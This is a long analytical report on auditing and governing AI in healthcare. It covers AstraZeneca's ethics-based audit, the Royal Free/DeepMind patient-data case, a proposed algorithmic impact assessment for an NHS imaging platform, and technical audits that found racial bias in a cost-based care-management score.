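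These commitments improve on the bare principles, but most still have no threshold. AstraZeneca could have made the commitment on datasets checkable by requiring every team to report the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in its training data, and to get the resolution board's approval if any group fell below a set share. The commitments under "accountable" cover proportionate governance and preventing harm but, oddly, don't mention anyone to whom the company would answer. That makes them much closer to the industry's definition of accountability than to Bovens's.

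### What the auditors examined

The audit took 14 weeks and had two parts. In the governance audit, the auditors assessed whether AstraZeneca's overall structures and processes for AI were sound and complete. In the project audits, they checked whether selected teams developing or using AI followed those processes. For both parts, they interviewed key decision-makers and reviewed samples of documents.

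Although the project audits were "in-depth", the auditors did not review any source code, datasets or model outputs, so no AI system underwent a technical audit. This surprised some employees. One said the talk was all about basic assumptions and complete documentation, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

The employee had a point. If the software that sorts side-effect reports underrated those written in clumsy English, the auditors could still have confirmed that the team had tested it, documented the tests and obtained approval. They would have learned about the flaw only if the team already knew about it and told them.

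Mökander and Floridi give three reasons for auditing a company's processes. Process auditors need less access to trade secrets, so companies are more likely to let them in. They can also help a company improve how it builds future systems, whereas a test of one finished system comes too late for that. And people can discuss who should do what more easily when nobody is looking for a culprit. These are good reasons to audit processes, but they don't justify auditing processes alone. Mökander and Floridi accept that such an audit can verify claims about a company's quality management but not the effects a self-learning system will have over time.

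The auditors asked open-ended questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair or robust, instead of using a yes/no checklist. An auditor told the researchers that the richest information came from listening to the answers and following up on them. The researchers found the audit most productive when AstraZeneca's experts and the auditors argued about how to measure a model's properties. Bluffing is harder in such a conversation than on a checklist. However, as with any open-ended audit, the results are hard to compare between business areas or from one year to the next.

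An outside firm conducted the audit, but AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it, and its audience was the company's own decision-makers. Senior management was the forum in Bovens's sense, since managers can question a project team and stop its funding. Patients, regulators and hospitals were not part of that forum, and the published study contains neither the auditors' report nor a verdict on any project.

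The audit took around 2,000 hours of AstraZeneca employees' time, roughly a year's work for one person, in addition to the auditors' fee. Mökander and Floridi argue that audits can pay for themselves because problems are cheaper to fix early. They cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in the testing phase than in the design phase. This argument is weaker for an audit that does not look for bugs. The savings would have to come from better processes, and the study did not measure those savings.

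*How a global biopharma became a leader in ethical AI*, by the professional services firm EY, describes a similar audit of an unnamed company. EY's team interviewed staff, read documents and evaluated a sample of projects, including ones for forecasting, tracking side effects and detecting disease early. The team found that the company did not always manage the risks of individual projects in line with its principles, and the company responded by setting minimum requirements for its teams. EY sells these audits, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that it found gaps and the client fixed them. Still, the finding is plausible and more useful than a general statement that the company takes ethics seriously.

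### How independent was the study?

Mökander and Floridi followed AstraZeneca for 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and took notes, both while employees prepared among themselves and while the auditors questioned them. All the meetings were online because of the pandemic. They also interviewed 18 people, some several times, for one to two hours each, and found new interviewees through earlier ones. They did not record the interviews, to put people at ease.

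This is a good way to learn how an audit unfolds, because people say things in meetings that don't appear in a final report. But 18 people is a small sample for a company of this size, and employees whose colleagues recommend them for an interview about AI ethics are probably more interested in the subject than most.

The researchers also had close ties to AstraZeneca, which funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, although the university administered the money. Under a confidentiality agreement with the audit firm, they had access to the audit meetings but cannot name the firm. They acknowledge that researchers in this position can feel pressure to report what the sponsor wants to hear, and say they set clear boundaries and told everyone involved that they would be constructively critical.

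A companion paper makes Mökander and Floridi's role look less detached. In *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024) say that they "helped guide and coordinate" the introduction of AI governance at AstraZeneca. Three of the five authors were AstraZeneca employees who had led that work, and the other two were Mökander and Floridi. A note describes the two academics as observers, so it is unclear how much guiding they did. The three employees also commented on earlier versions of the audit study.

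The study's unflattering details are probably its most reliable part, because the sponsor had no reason to want them in print. The claim that AstraZeneca is highly representative of other large firms deserves more caution, since few firms let researchers watch. The researchers set out to describe the difficulties of auditing rather than measure its effects, so the study doesn't show whether AstraZeneca's AI became any safer or fairer.

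### Deciding what counts as AI

AstraZeneca had to decide which systems its principles applied to, which took "countless meetings", according to Mökander and colleagues. The internal audit department worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add paperwork to methods that had worked well for years. One manager insisted that their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques.

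The company avoided the disagreement by using a list of capabilities, such as emulating a cognitive task, instead of a definition. Its playbook also gives examples of what is in and out of scope. A t-test, a routine calculation for comparing the averages of two groups, is out of scope when a researcher runs it as part of a data analysis. But an automated statistical test is in scope if it informs decisions that affect people, such as which arm of a clinical trial a patient joins. The mathematics may be equally simple in both cases, but an error in the automated test could put a patient on the wrong treatment.

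This seems the right distinction for an ethics policy, and staff can apply it without defining intelligence. But examples leave many cases undecided. A program might, for instance, rank hospitals by how fast they are likely to recruit patients for a trial. It doesn't assign anyone to a treatment, but it influences who gets the chance to take part. Managers could reasonably disagree about whether the policy covers it, and they have an incentive to decide it doesn't because that means less paperwork.

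Mökander and colleagues point out that a company choosing a scope has to trade off precision, ease of use and generality. "Any software that affects patients" is broad and easy to remember, but so vague that it might include an appointment calendar. A list of named products is precise and easy to apply, but it will not cover next year's products. A long technical definition might be precise and general, but most managers would need help to use it.

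Systems within scope then get a low, medium or high risk rating, based on how they could affect people and the company and how much they decide without human judgement. Higher ratings bring stricter requirements, so a team's first estimate of its system's risk affects what it must do afterwards.

### Auditing without an inventory

A list of examples helps managers classify individual systems, but AstraZeneca's flexible approach made it difficult to compile an inventory of all its systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to identify and select projects to examine.

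Letting managers choose which systems are audited is perhaps the most serious weakness of the audit. Suppose a company has 200 AI systems and 20 of them violate its principles. An auditor who picks ten at random has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the 20. If managers pick the ten, they will probably choose projects with tidy documents and a leader who explains them well, and the chance could be close to zero. A clean result would then be almost no evidence about the other 190. This can happen even when managers are hiding nothing, because someone who sincerely believes their team does no AI will not put its systems forward.

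Mökander and Floridi do not report that anyone at AstraZeneca steered the auditors away from bad projects, but without a full list of projects, no one could show that this hadn't happened.

Many other companies seem to be in the same position. The law firm White & Case (2026) surveyed drug companies, medical device makers, animal health companies and healthcare providers. About 57% had principles for the responsible use of AI, but only about 30% had an inventory of their AI tools.

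One fairly easy remedy is to connect the inventory to the risk rating by having every team file its rating, including "low" and "out of scope", in a central register with a one-sentence explanation. The auditor could then draw a random sample from each category. Low ratings would deserve particular attention, because a high-risk system misrated as low-risk gets the least scrutiny. Hospitals can use registers in a similar way.

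### Different ideas of risk

The audit showed that people across the company meant different things by risk, so their ratings were not comparable. Many employees in research and development work with patients or their data, and they tended to think of risks to patients. One interviewee said that colleagues with a background in data protection immediately thought of privacy breaches when they heard "AI ethics". People in the commercial part of the company, which mostly uses analytics software as a sales tool, usually thought of financial or contractual risks.

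Each view makes sense for the job, but the difference could affect which systems the resolution board sees. A sales team might rate a program that suggests which doctors to visit as low risk because little money is at stake. A researcher might ask whether the program steers information about a new medicine away from doctors in poor areas. If the sales team does the rating, the board may never see the program.

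The two papers on AstraZeneca differ somewhat on how to audit the different parts of the company. Mökander and Floridi would use the same procedures everywhere to check compliance, and adapt the open-ended questions about risk to each business area. Mökander and colleagues doubt that a multinational can always check every part of itself against the same substantive standards, since regulations vary between countries and sectors. They would put every area through a risk audit in which local managers justify their choices. The second approach is probably more realistic for a company like AstraZeneca. But it gives managers a large say in defining the risks auditors ask them about, so a few fixed questions for everybody would help, beginning with whether the system could harm a patient.

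### Getting the message to staff

AstraZeneca spent six months drafting the principles and about another year embedding them across its business areas. Employees receive many messages about governance and have limited attention for them. Even during the audit, some teams did not know about the compliance document. An auditor can learn from such a team how well the company communicated the rules, but not whether the rules work.

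Mökander and Floridi found that communication worked best when senior executives supported it and when staff could see how the principles related to their daily tasks. One employee said that working with the ethics team had raised new points to consider when developing an AI system.

The approaching audit helped to spread awareness of the principles, as managers discussed them with their teams. It also gave business areas a reason to set up governance that they could show to the auditors. Some interviewees thought that this went too far, and one had to remind colleagues that the audit was not the reason for doing the work. An expected audit tends to show a company at its best, but much of the benefit may come from the preparation, in which case a company that audits itself only once will lose a good part of that benefit.

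### Outside partners and actual outcomes

AstraZeneca obtains some of its AI from suppliers and develops some with partners. It has worked with the British company BenevolentAI on chronic kidney disease, for example, and with the American company GRAIL on the early detection of cancer. The compliance document commits to inclusive datasets, but this was hard to check for systems from outside the company because neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see how suppliers had trained their models. When the auditors asked about the training data for one system, an employee replied that the team had no access to the data and had tried and failed to get it.

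If a company applies its principles more strictly to its own projects than to work done by others, managers have a reason to outsource the projects most likely to fail an audit. Floridi calls the export of unethical work to places with weaker rules "ethics dumping". Both papers recommend adding ethical criteria to the existing process for buying software, and Mökander and Floridi would also write them into contracts with research partners. The IFPMA (2022), the drug industry's international association, applies its AI principles to systems that companies get from third parties as well as those they build. Such criteria will help only if the buyer insists on them before signing, because a supplier has little reason to hand over its data afterwards.

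Even for AstraZeneca's own systems, the auditors had no agreed way to measure whether the principles had improved anything. There are more than 20 measures of fairness, and some are incompatible with each other. Staff may also work to improve whichever measure the company picks without improving what it is supposed to measure. Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main purpose of such measures is to start ethical discussions and inform a system's design, rather than to decide whether the system is ethical.

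That is sensible advice for a design team, but a forum needs a standard that the company can fail to meet. If staff and auditors debate which measure of fairness suits a system, they should finish by choosing one, setting a threshold and agreeing what will happen if the system misses it. Otherwise, next year's auditors can only check whether the discussions are continuing.

### What AstraZeneca has published since

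According to AstraZeneca's *Sustainability Report 2021* (2023), the company published a Responsible AI Standard Operating Procedure in October 2021 to help put the principles into practice. The audit took place in the same quarter, so the auditors can't have seen much of how the procedure worked. On the page about AI ethics, AstraZeneca mentions that the ratings firm EthicsGrade placed it seventh among more than 200 companies for corporate AI ethics, but it does not mention the audit.

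The company has since expanded its AI governance organisation. GRC World Forums, a conference organiser, lists Oliver Patel as AstraZeneca's head of enterprise AI governance, leading a global team. The business school IMD reports that the company has launched training for all staff, including an accreditation in generative AI.

AstraZeneca has also been trying to speed up its reviews. Brian Dummann, whose team is reorganising them, told CDO Magazine that separate groups used to handle privacy, security and AI governance. The company now wants each project team to fill out one assessment covering several areas, after which reviewers decide where to look more closely. A new group, the AI Accelerator, brings together technology, legal, compliance and governance staff. Processes that once took weeks or months are supposed to take hours or days.

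The single assessment fits Mökander and Floridi's advice not to duplicate procedures, and its results could feed an inventory if every project has to complete it. Its speed is more worrying, because a few hours may be enough to assess a tool that summarises meetings but not to find out what data a supplier used to train a model for clinical trials. Much therefore depends on whether the first assessment identifies the projects that need a slower review.

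AstraZeneca's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, lists failure to manage data and AI properly among the risks to the business. The company warns investors that AI can amplify bias, perform unreliably and directly harm people, and that these risks may grow as it uses AI more in sensitive areas such as clinical trials. It says that commercial pressure to adopt AI is one source of new risks, but also that it could fall behind competitors if it fails to exploit the technology. This is franker than most statements of principle. But outsiders can learn from these publications only that AstraZeneca has rules, staff and training for AI, not what share of its projects meets the five principles.

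Regulators have begun to describe the evidence they want to see. In January 2026, the EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, published guiding principles for AI in drug development. Under these principles, developers should keep detailed, verifiable records of where their data came from and how they processed it. They should also assess how the complete system performs, including how people interact with the AI. An audit like AstraZeneca's could show whether the records exist, but someone would still have to test the system.

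## Access to patient data at the Royal Free and in the NHS imaging platform

Many developers can't start without patient records, so an organisation that holds them is in a strong position, unlike AstraZeneca, which could not get a supplier's training data. The organisation can ask what a developer wants the records for and who might be harmed, and refuse access if the answers are poor. The Royal Free hospitals in London handed over records in 2015 and faced questions only afterwards. A few years later, researchers designed a process for a national collection of medical images in which developers would have to answer such questions before getting access.

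### What the Royal Free shared

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust signed an information-sharing agreement with Google on 29 September 2015. DeepMind, Google's London AI company, was building an app called Streams to alert clinicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In October the trust transferred identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, and a live feed added more data until September 2017.

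According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), the transfer covered people who had attended the trust's hospitals in the previous five years, and others whose blood samples had only passed through its laboratories. The records showed admissions, discharges, tests and results, and some included free-text notes by staff. The patients did not know about the transfer, and nobody asked for their consent.

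Streams did not use machine learning. According to Royal Free London, it applied a simple decision tree already in use across the NHS, so DeepMind did not need patient records to train it. DeepMind designed the app with made-up data and used real records to test its safety. DeepMind held the records of 1.6 million patients, and a Google witness said the tests used those of 200 to 300. Lawyers for the patients argued that the tests used all 1.6 million, and the Court of Appeal left the point open.

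The hospital had a practical reason to transfer so many records. A doctor who receives an alert wants to see the patient's history, and any former patient might turn up in an emergency department. But Streams went live only in February 2017, about 16 months after the transfer, and until then doctors did not need the records for this purpose.

The case matters for AI because a hospital has to decide how much patient data to share, for what purpose and with what consent, whether or not the software uses AI. Machine learning was also part of the wider plan. In the month of the transfer, Google and DeepMind applied for ethics approval to use it to predict kidney injury and general deterioration. They received approval in November 2015 but did not pursue the project. In January 2016, DeepMind and the trust signed a five-year memorandum about much broader research.

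Outsiders could not easily find out what the agreement allowed. The National Data Guardian (2016), who advises on the confidentiality of health data, summarised the trust's position in a letter that June. The trust regarded the project purely as direct care, meaning the treatment of individual patients, for which clinicians can usually assume consent. It also said that the contract barred DeepMind from using the data for research or other secondary purposes. The Court of Appeal, however, states that Google and DeepMind had a contractual right to use the data for more than direct care. Outsiders would have needed to read the contract to hold either party to its commitments, but in 2015 the parties had not even publicised the project.

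### The regulator's finding

The campaign group medConfidential complained in June 2016, according to its *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, investigated for about a year and ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. In its announcement, *Royal Free* (2017), the ICO singled out the trust's failure to tell patients adequately that it would use their data in the test.

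The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which later acted for the patients, quotes two further criticisms from the ICO's letter. The contract had not done enough to ensure that DeepMind processed only the minimum data for limited purposes, and the trust had not carried out a privacy impact assessment (a documented check of privacy risks) before the project began.

The ruling was against the trust alone. In data-protection law the trust was the "controller", which decides how and why to use the data, and DeepMind was a "processor" acting on its instructions. In DeepMind's response, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) conceded that the company had underestimated the rules on patient data. They had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians, and had not seen that they were also accountable for it to patients and the public. By then the company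 had replaced the 2015 agreement with a much fuller contract, which it published. The admission is unusually frank, though it was easier to make because the regulator had held only the trust legally responsible.

The ICO did not impose a fine. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), doubted that it could have, since the law at the time required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Instead, the trust signed an undertaking to put the project on a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy, and commission an outside audit. In Bovens's terms, the ICO was a forum that asked questions, passed judgement and imposed a mild consequence, but it did so 21 months after the transfer, when Streams was already in use on the wards.

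### What the 2018 audit left out

The trust commissioned the audit from the law firm Linklaters and published it in June 2018. The auditors concluded that the trust's use of Streams was lawful, that DeepMind used patient information only to provide the app, and that nothing cast doubt on the security of the data. Three of their recommendations concerned DeepMind: that the contract should require DeepMind to warn the trust about any instruction it thought broke data-protection law, that the company should keep checking what its staff did with remote access, and that the trust should end the 2016 memorandum. In July 2019 the ICO confirmed that the trust had completed everything in the undertaking.

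DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* describes the subject of the audit as the trust's "current" arrangements for processing data. By 2018 the original agreement was no longer in force. An audit of current arrangements can show that an organisation has corrected its practices, but it doesn't explain how 1.6 million records came to leave the hospital under a thin contract. The conclusions the trust highlighted don't cover who approved the transfer or whether a much smaller transfer would have been enough. It was also a legal audit, so it provides no evidence on whether the alerts helped patients.

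The auditors did look back at whether the trust had breached its duty of confidence by testing Streams on patient records. They concluded that it had not, because testing could count as part of direct care, but officials disagreed. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, then asked the National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott, for her view. Almost three years after the transfer, Denham (2018) wrote that she knew of no guidance on how health organisations could respect confidentiality when they introduce technology like Streams.

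In her reply, the National Data Guardian (2018) discussed the auditors' "clinician conscience" test, which is based on the conscience of the clinician who holds the information. She said she had no power to rule on the common law but had considered case law, professional guidance and what patients and the public expect. She did not accept that testing Streams was direct care.

Her view seems the better one. If testing new software counts as treating patients, any company that builds a tool with a hospital can obtain identifiable records by relying on consent that nobody gave. The trust could instead have used section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which permits organisations to share confidential patient information without consent in specific circumstances.

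### Prismall v Google

The disagreement over confidentiality was for a court to decide, and Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, tried to bring it before one. He first sued under data-protection law, but dropped that claim after the Supreme Court rejected a similar mass claim in *Lloyd v Google* in 2021. He then sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients for misuse of private information.

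Under the English rules, one person can represent others only if they all have "the same interest" in the claim. Both sides accepted that each of the 1.6 million patients therefore needed a realistic chance of winning. The judges had to consider the weakest possible case, that of a patient who went to the hospital once, for nothing sensitive, was not upset by the transfer, and might have posted the whole story online. The Court of Appeal gave the example of a visit to Chase Farm hospital for a suspected broken leg that turned out to be bruised. Such a patient may have no reasonable expectation of privacy about that visit, so the claim failed for everyone. The High Court dismissed the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected Prismall's appeal in December 2024.

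Neither court ruled that the transfer was lawful. The Court of Appeal stressed that individual patients might still have good claims if they were not out of time. Google had cited press interviews in which two patients, including Prismall, discussed their treatment. Prismall had talked about his liver transplant to encourage organ donation. The judges found Google's reliance on these interviews unattractive from a company that had used large quantities of patient data for its own commercial purposes without the patients' knowledge or consent.

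Still, few people will sue Google individually over a small sum. *The Data Brief* (5 Essex Chambers, 2025) argues that the judgment probably marks the end of representative claims in information law. If so, patients whose records a hospital shares improperly will depend almost entirely on the regulator. The courts were also very slow, and the Royal Free had stopped using Streams before the first judgment.

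### Seven steps before a developer gets any images

An *algorithmic impact assessment* is a written study of how an AI project is likely to affect people, done before the project goes ahead. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body for data and AI, designed one for the NHS AI Lab, which was then planning a National Medical Imaging Platform. The platform would gather chest X-rays and CT and MRI scans from across the country, and companies and academics could apply to use the images to train or test their models.

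The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) describes only one such process already in use, the Canadian government's. Canadian officials answer 60 questions online about their own system and receive an impact score. The institute wanted somebody other than the applicant to judge the answers, so it gave that job to a data access committee, which would act as the forum and could refuse to release the images.

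The following example shows how the process would work for a company of ten people that wants chest CT scans to train a program to find lung nodules, small growths that are sometimes early cancers. The company and its answers are invented, but the steps are the institute's.

1. **The team examines its own project.** The project lead takes colleagues through a template for two or three hours, and a notetaker spends another hour or two writing up the answers. They state what the program is for and whom it affects, then describe the best and worst cases. In the best case, it finds cancers earlier. In the worst, it misses nodules on scans from older machines, which are more common in poorer areas. The team considers how serious, urgent, fixable and detectable each harm would be, and proposes remedies. Here it promises to test the program separately on each type of scanner.
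2. **The committee filters applications.** An administrator checks that the template is complete. Committee members with no conflict of interest then check that the answers are serious, free of jargon and reveal no unacceptable danger. The company's first draft is full of technical terms, so they send it back.
3. **Patients and members of the public question the team.** The NHS AI Lab recruits a paid panel of 25 to 30 people, with an emphasis on groups that such exercises usually miss. Between 8 and 12 of them attend a three-hour workshop on the project. The developers present it in plain English for 20 minutes and take questions. The panel then discusses who could gain or lose, and votes on which effects matter most. Independent experts help, and a rapporteur keeps a record that the panel checks. One panellist points out that most nodules are harmless, and asks who will look after the people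 who spend months waiting for a second scan.
4. **The team revises its assessment.** It adds the panellist's concern and a remedy, which is to tune the program so that it ignores the smallest nodules. The panel has two to four weeks to comment.
5. **The committee decides.** It has at least 11 members, drawn from the social sciences, medicine, computing, law, patient groups and the AI Lab, and it decides by majority vote. It compares the team's document with the rapporteur's record, so it would notice if the company had left out the question about waiting. It can refuse access or demand more work.
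6. **The AI Lab publishes the result.** The completed assessment goes into a central repository with the name of someone at the company who will answer questions. The committee publishes its decision within a month.
7. **The team revisits the assessment.** It does so after any significant change to the program, and in any case after two years. The committee can make this a condition of keeping access.

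The first step alone would be little better than a checklist. The design depends on the third step, where people outside the company can disagree with it, and the fifth, where someone can refuse it the images. Approval would cover only access to the images, not whether a hospital should use the finished program.

### Objections to the design

The institute's estimates for recruiting, administering and paying a patient panel for a batch of five projects total £19,000 to £28,000, excluding staff time and rooms. This is probably too high, because it includes paying all 30 panellists to attend all five workshops, while the design calls for no more than 12 at each. Even the upper figure is less than £6,000 per project. The AI Lab would run the workshops centrally. An earlier version had applicants run their own, but interviews showed that small companies struggled to recruit patients, and the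 designers worried that applicants would play down any criticism they heard.

Time may be a bigger constraint than money. A popular national platform might attract hundreds of applications, each needing a workshop and a decision from a committee that meets once a month. The designers suggest holding workshops in quarterly batches and perhaps later letting similar projects share one. They advise against reserving workshops for the riskiest projects at the start, because the committee would have to guess which projects were riskiest before hearing from any patients. This is a good argument during a trial, but a workshop for every project would be difficult to sustain with hundreds of applications.

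The process also relies on what applicants report about themselves. The panel and the rapporteur are meant to check this, and they should catch a team that has overlooked an obvious harm or concealed a complaint, but they can't catch a false technical claim. If the nodule company said that its program worked equally well on old scanners, nobody in the seven steps would run the program to find out. The institute left clinical performance to medical device regulation to avoid duplication. Several interviewees also warned that teams who know the document will be public may write it as public relations. The designers accept this risk for the sake of openness, though their publication plan is rather cautious. It provides for access "by request" and leaves out projects that fail at the filtering stage, which might be the most instructive.

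The committee's independence is limited too, as its designers admit. Only two of its 11 members would represent patients, it would sit within the NHS, and it would have no basis in statute, so a change in funding could end it. The Royal Free case is a reason to worry about this, because the trust had the power to refuse DeepMind the records but also wanted the app. A health service that wants more AI could easily face the same conflict, and two of the committee's members would come from the body whose job was to promote AI.

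The design is weakest after a developer has received the images. The institute concedes that its assessment can identify harms but may not be able to remedy them. It points to the two-year review, the committee's power to withdraw access, and the existing system for reporting incidents with medical devices. But the team itself would usually judge whether a change was significant enough to trigger a review. Withdrawing access is also much less effective after training, because the company keeps the model it trained on the images. The NHS would do better to write the promised remedies into the data contract. The nodule company would then have to report its results for each type of scanner or stop selling the program.

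This process might not have prevented the trouble at the Royal Free. The template focuses on the effects of the product, and Streams was a fairly sensible product. The institute left most privacy questions to a separate data protection impact assessment, which it also wanted applicants to submit. The Royal Free had failed to carry out a check of that kind before it started. A panel of patients might still have helped, because somebody would probably have asked why the company needed five years of records from people with healthy kidneys.

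### What governs access in 2026

These arguments remain largely untested, because the process was probably never used. In February 2022 the imaging platform was still a proposal with no database, and it does not seem to have opened to developers since. The Ada Lovelace Institute's later web page *Ethics and accountability in practice* describes developing the framework with NHS staff and health start-ups, but mentions no application that went through it. The designers had said that such assessments were not ready for general use and needed trials.

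Developers who want NHS data in 2026 face several separate checks. Data-protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, but the developer need not publish it. Anyone who wants confidential patient records without consent needs a legal route such as section 251. Research within the NHS needs approval from the Health Research Authority, whose ethics committees examine a study's methods but not its broader effects on society. Particular datasets may also have their own access committees. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU must also meet the AI Act's data-governance requirements.

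The most important change since the Royal Free agreement is that national policy has, since 2022, favoured *secure data environments*, in which researchers analyse records on computers the NHS controls and do not receive a copy. In April 2025 the government also announced a Health Data Research Service, intended as a single point of access to health data. With a secure data environment, the Royal Free could have given DeepMind access to the few hundred records it needed for testing, monitored what its staff opened, and withdrawn their access if necessary. Such an environment controls how a developer handles records, but somebody still has to decide whether a project should have access to them. The institute's design would have given patients a regular part in that decision.

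## Two audits of single algorithms

In a technical audit, someone tests the system itself, either by feeding it cases or by collecting outputs it has already produced, and compares the results with what happened to the patients. Nobody ran any software in AstraZeneca's audit, and the NHS imaging committee would have had to take a developer's technical claims on trust. Two published technical audits show the process in detail, one of a score that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care and one of a program that looks for broken hips on X-rays. Both systems did very well on the usual measures of accuracy but had serious faults.

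### Equal scores, unequal illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because each place is expensive, hospitals use software to find the patients who need one most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of one of the most widely used of these tools.

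The researchers worked with a large academic hospital, where the software turned each patient's insurance claims from the previous year into a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them. Using records from 2013 to 2015, the researchers compared 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black with 43,539 who described themselves as white.

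The researchers tested whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill on average, as they should be if the score measures how much care people need. With R for the score and H for a patient's later health, the condition is E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white], where E means the average. Statisticians call this *calibration*. Of the many competing measures of fairness, this one fits how the hospital used the score. The researchers measured health mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict.

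Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The differences in severity were found through measurements and blood tests, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses can't easily explain them.

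The researchers simulated a fairer list to estimate how many places would go to different patients. They repeatedly swapped a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

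The software did not use race as an input. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and this choice of target caused the problem.

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and the figures were similarly close among those with the highest scores. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate how ill Black patients were. People who can't get time off work or have no transport see a doctor less often, so they cost less even when they are just as ill. Obermeyer and colleagues also mention lower trust in the health system and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients, though they did not measure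 how much each factor contributed.

There were sensible reasons to use cost as the target. The programme was partly meant to save money, sicker patients generally cost more, and insurers already hold the data. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated ten widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table shows who and what each model captured among the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

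| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%, with a fairly modest loss of accuracy in predicting cost. That share is still well below the simulation's 46.5%, probably because the simulation used patients' actual later illnesses, which a model can only predict.

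Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a development experiment, and the researchers could only hope that a future version of the product would include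 the change.

Unlike the academics who watched AstraZeneca's audit, these researchers received no money from the manufacturer and had no confidentiality agreement with it. They also had no power over the manufacturer, which responded well but could have ignored them with bad publicity as the only likely consequence.

### Why the paperwork would have looked fine

The manufacturer could truthfully have written in a model card that the model predicts next year's costs from insurance claims, that it does not use race, and that its predictions are about equally accurate for Black and white patients. An auditor who checked whether the company had documented its model and tested it for racial bias could then have marked both requirements as met.

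Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam make a similar point in an essay included in Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021). They argue that even a completely transparent view of this algorithm did not expose the bias, because the fault was in how its makers had formulated the problem. Finding the bias required analysing inputs, outputs and patients' outcomes together.

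A careful reader of the model card might have noticed that the tool was meant to find the patients with the greatest need but predicted which patients would cost the most. That would have been a good reason to investigate, but because cost and illness usually go together, the reader could not have told from the card how many patients the mismatch affected.

The hospital was better placed to find the disparity because it had both the scores and its patients' diagnoses and blood tests. It could have compared them in any year without seeing the software's code. Explaining the disparity was harder because the researchers needed to know what the model was trained to predict.

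### A framework for medical audits

Obermeyer and colleagues knew which question to ask, but hospital staff who want to audit a new tool may not. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) proposed a procedure to help staff find questions.

They built it on a more general framework from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. In that framework, a company's own employees audit an AI product before launch to check whether it meets the company's stated principles. Employees have better access than outsiders and can find faults before the product harms anyone. Raji and colleagues describe such work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and concede that it can turn into reputation management.

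Liu and colleagues kept the five stages but changed much of what happens in them. The original framework begins with an ethical review and a social impact assessment because it has to cover anything from a photo booth to a tool for detecting child abuse. Liu and colleagues assume that medical AI exists to improve health and to share the benefits fairly, so their auditors start with the tool's specific use and intended effect. Their version also includes a map of the clinical task around the software. They expect hospitals to carry out audits too, even though hospitals usually can't alter the product.

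| Stage | What it produces | Developer's part | Hospital's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Statements of intended use and intended impact | Defines what the tool is for | Checks that its own use matches, and defines the impact it wants |
| Mapping | A map of the system and the clinical task, and a ranked list of risks | Reports known risks of the system and its training data | Reports risks in the clinical task, important patient groups and unusual inputs |
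| Artifact collection | A completed checklist of documents, data and earlier test results | Supplies a model summary and datasheets for its training and test data | Supplies a datasheet for local data |
| Testing | Lists of errors and results for subgroups | Runs all the tests | Runs the same tests, with adversarial ones if possible |
| Reflection | A summary report, a plan for reducing risks and a plan for the next audit | Retrains the model, moves its threshold or changes its intended use | Adds human checks, restricts the tool or withdraws it |

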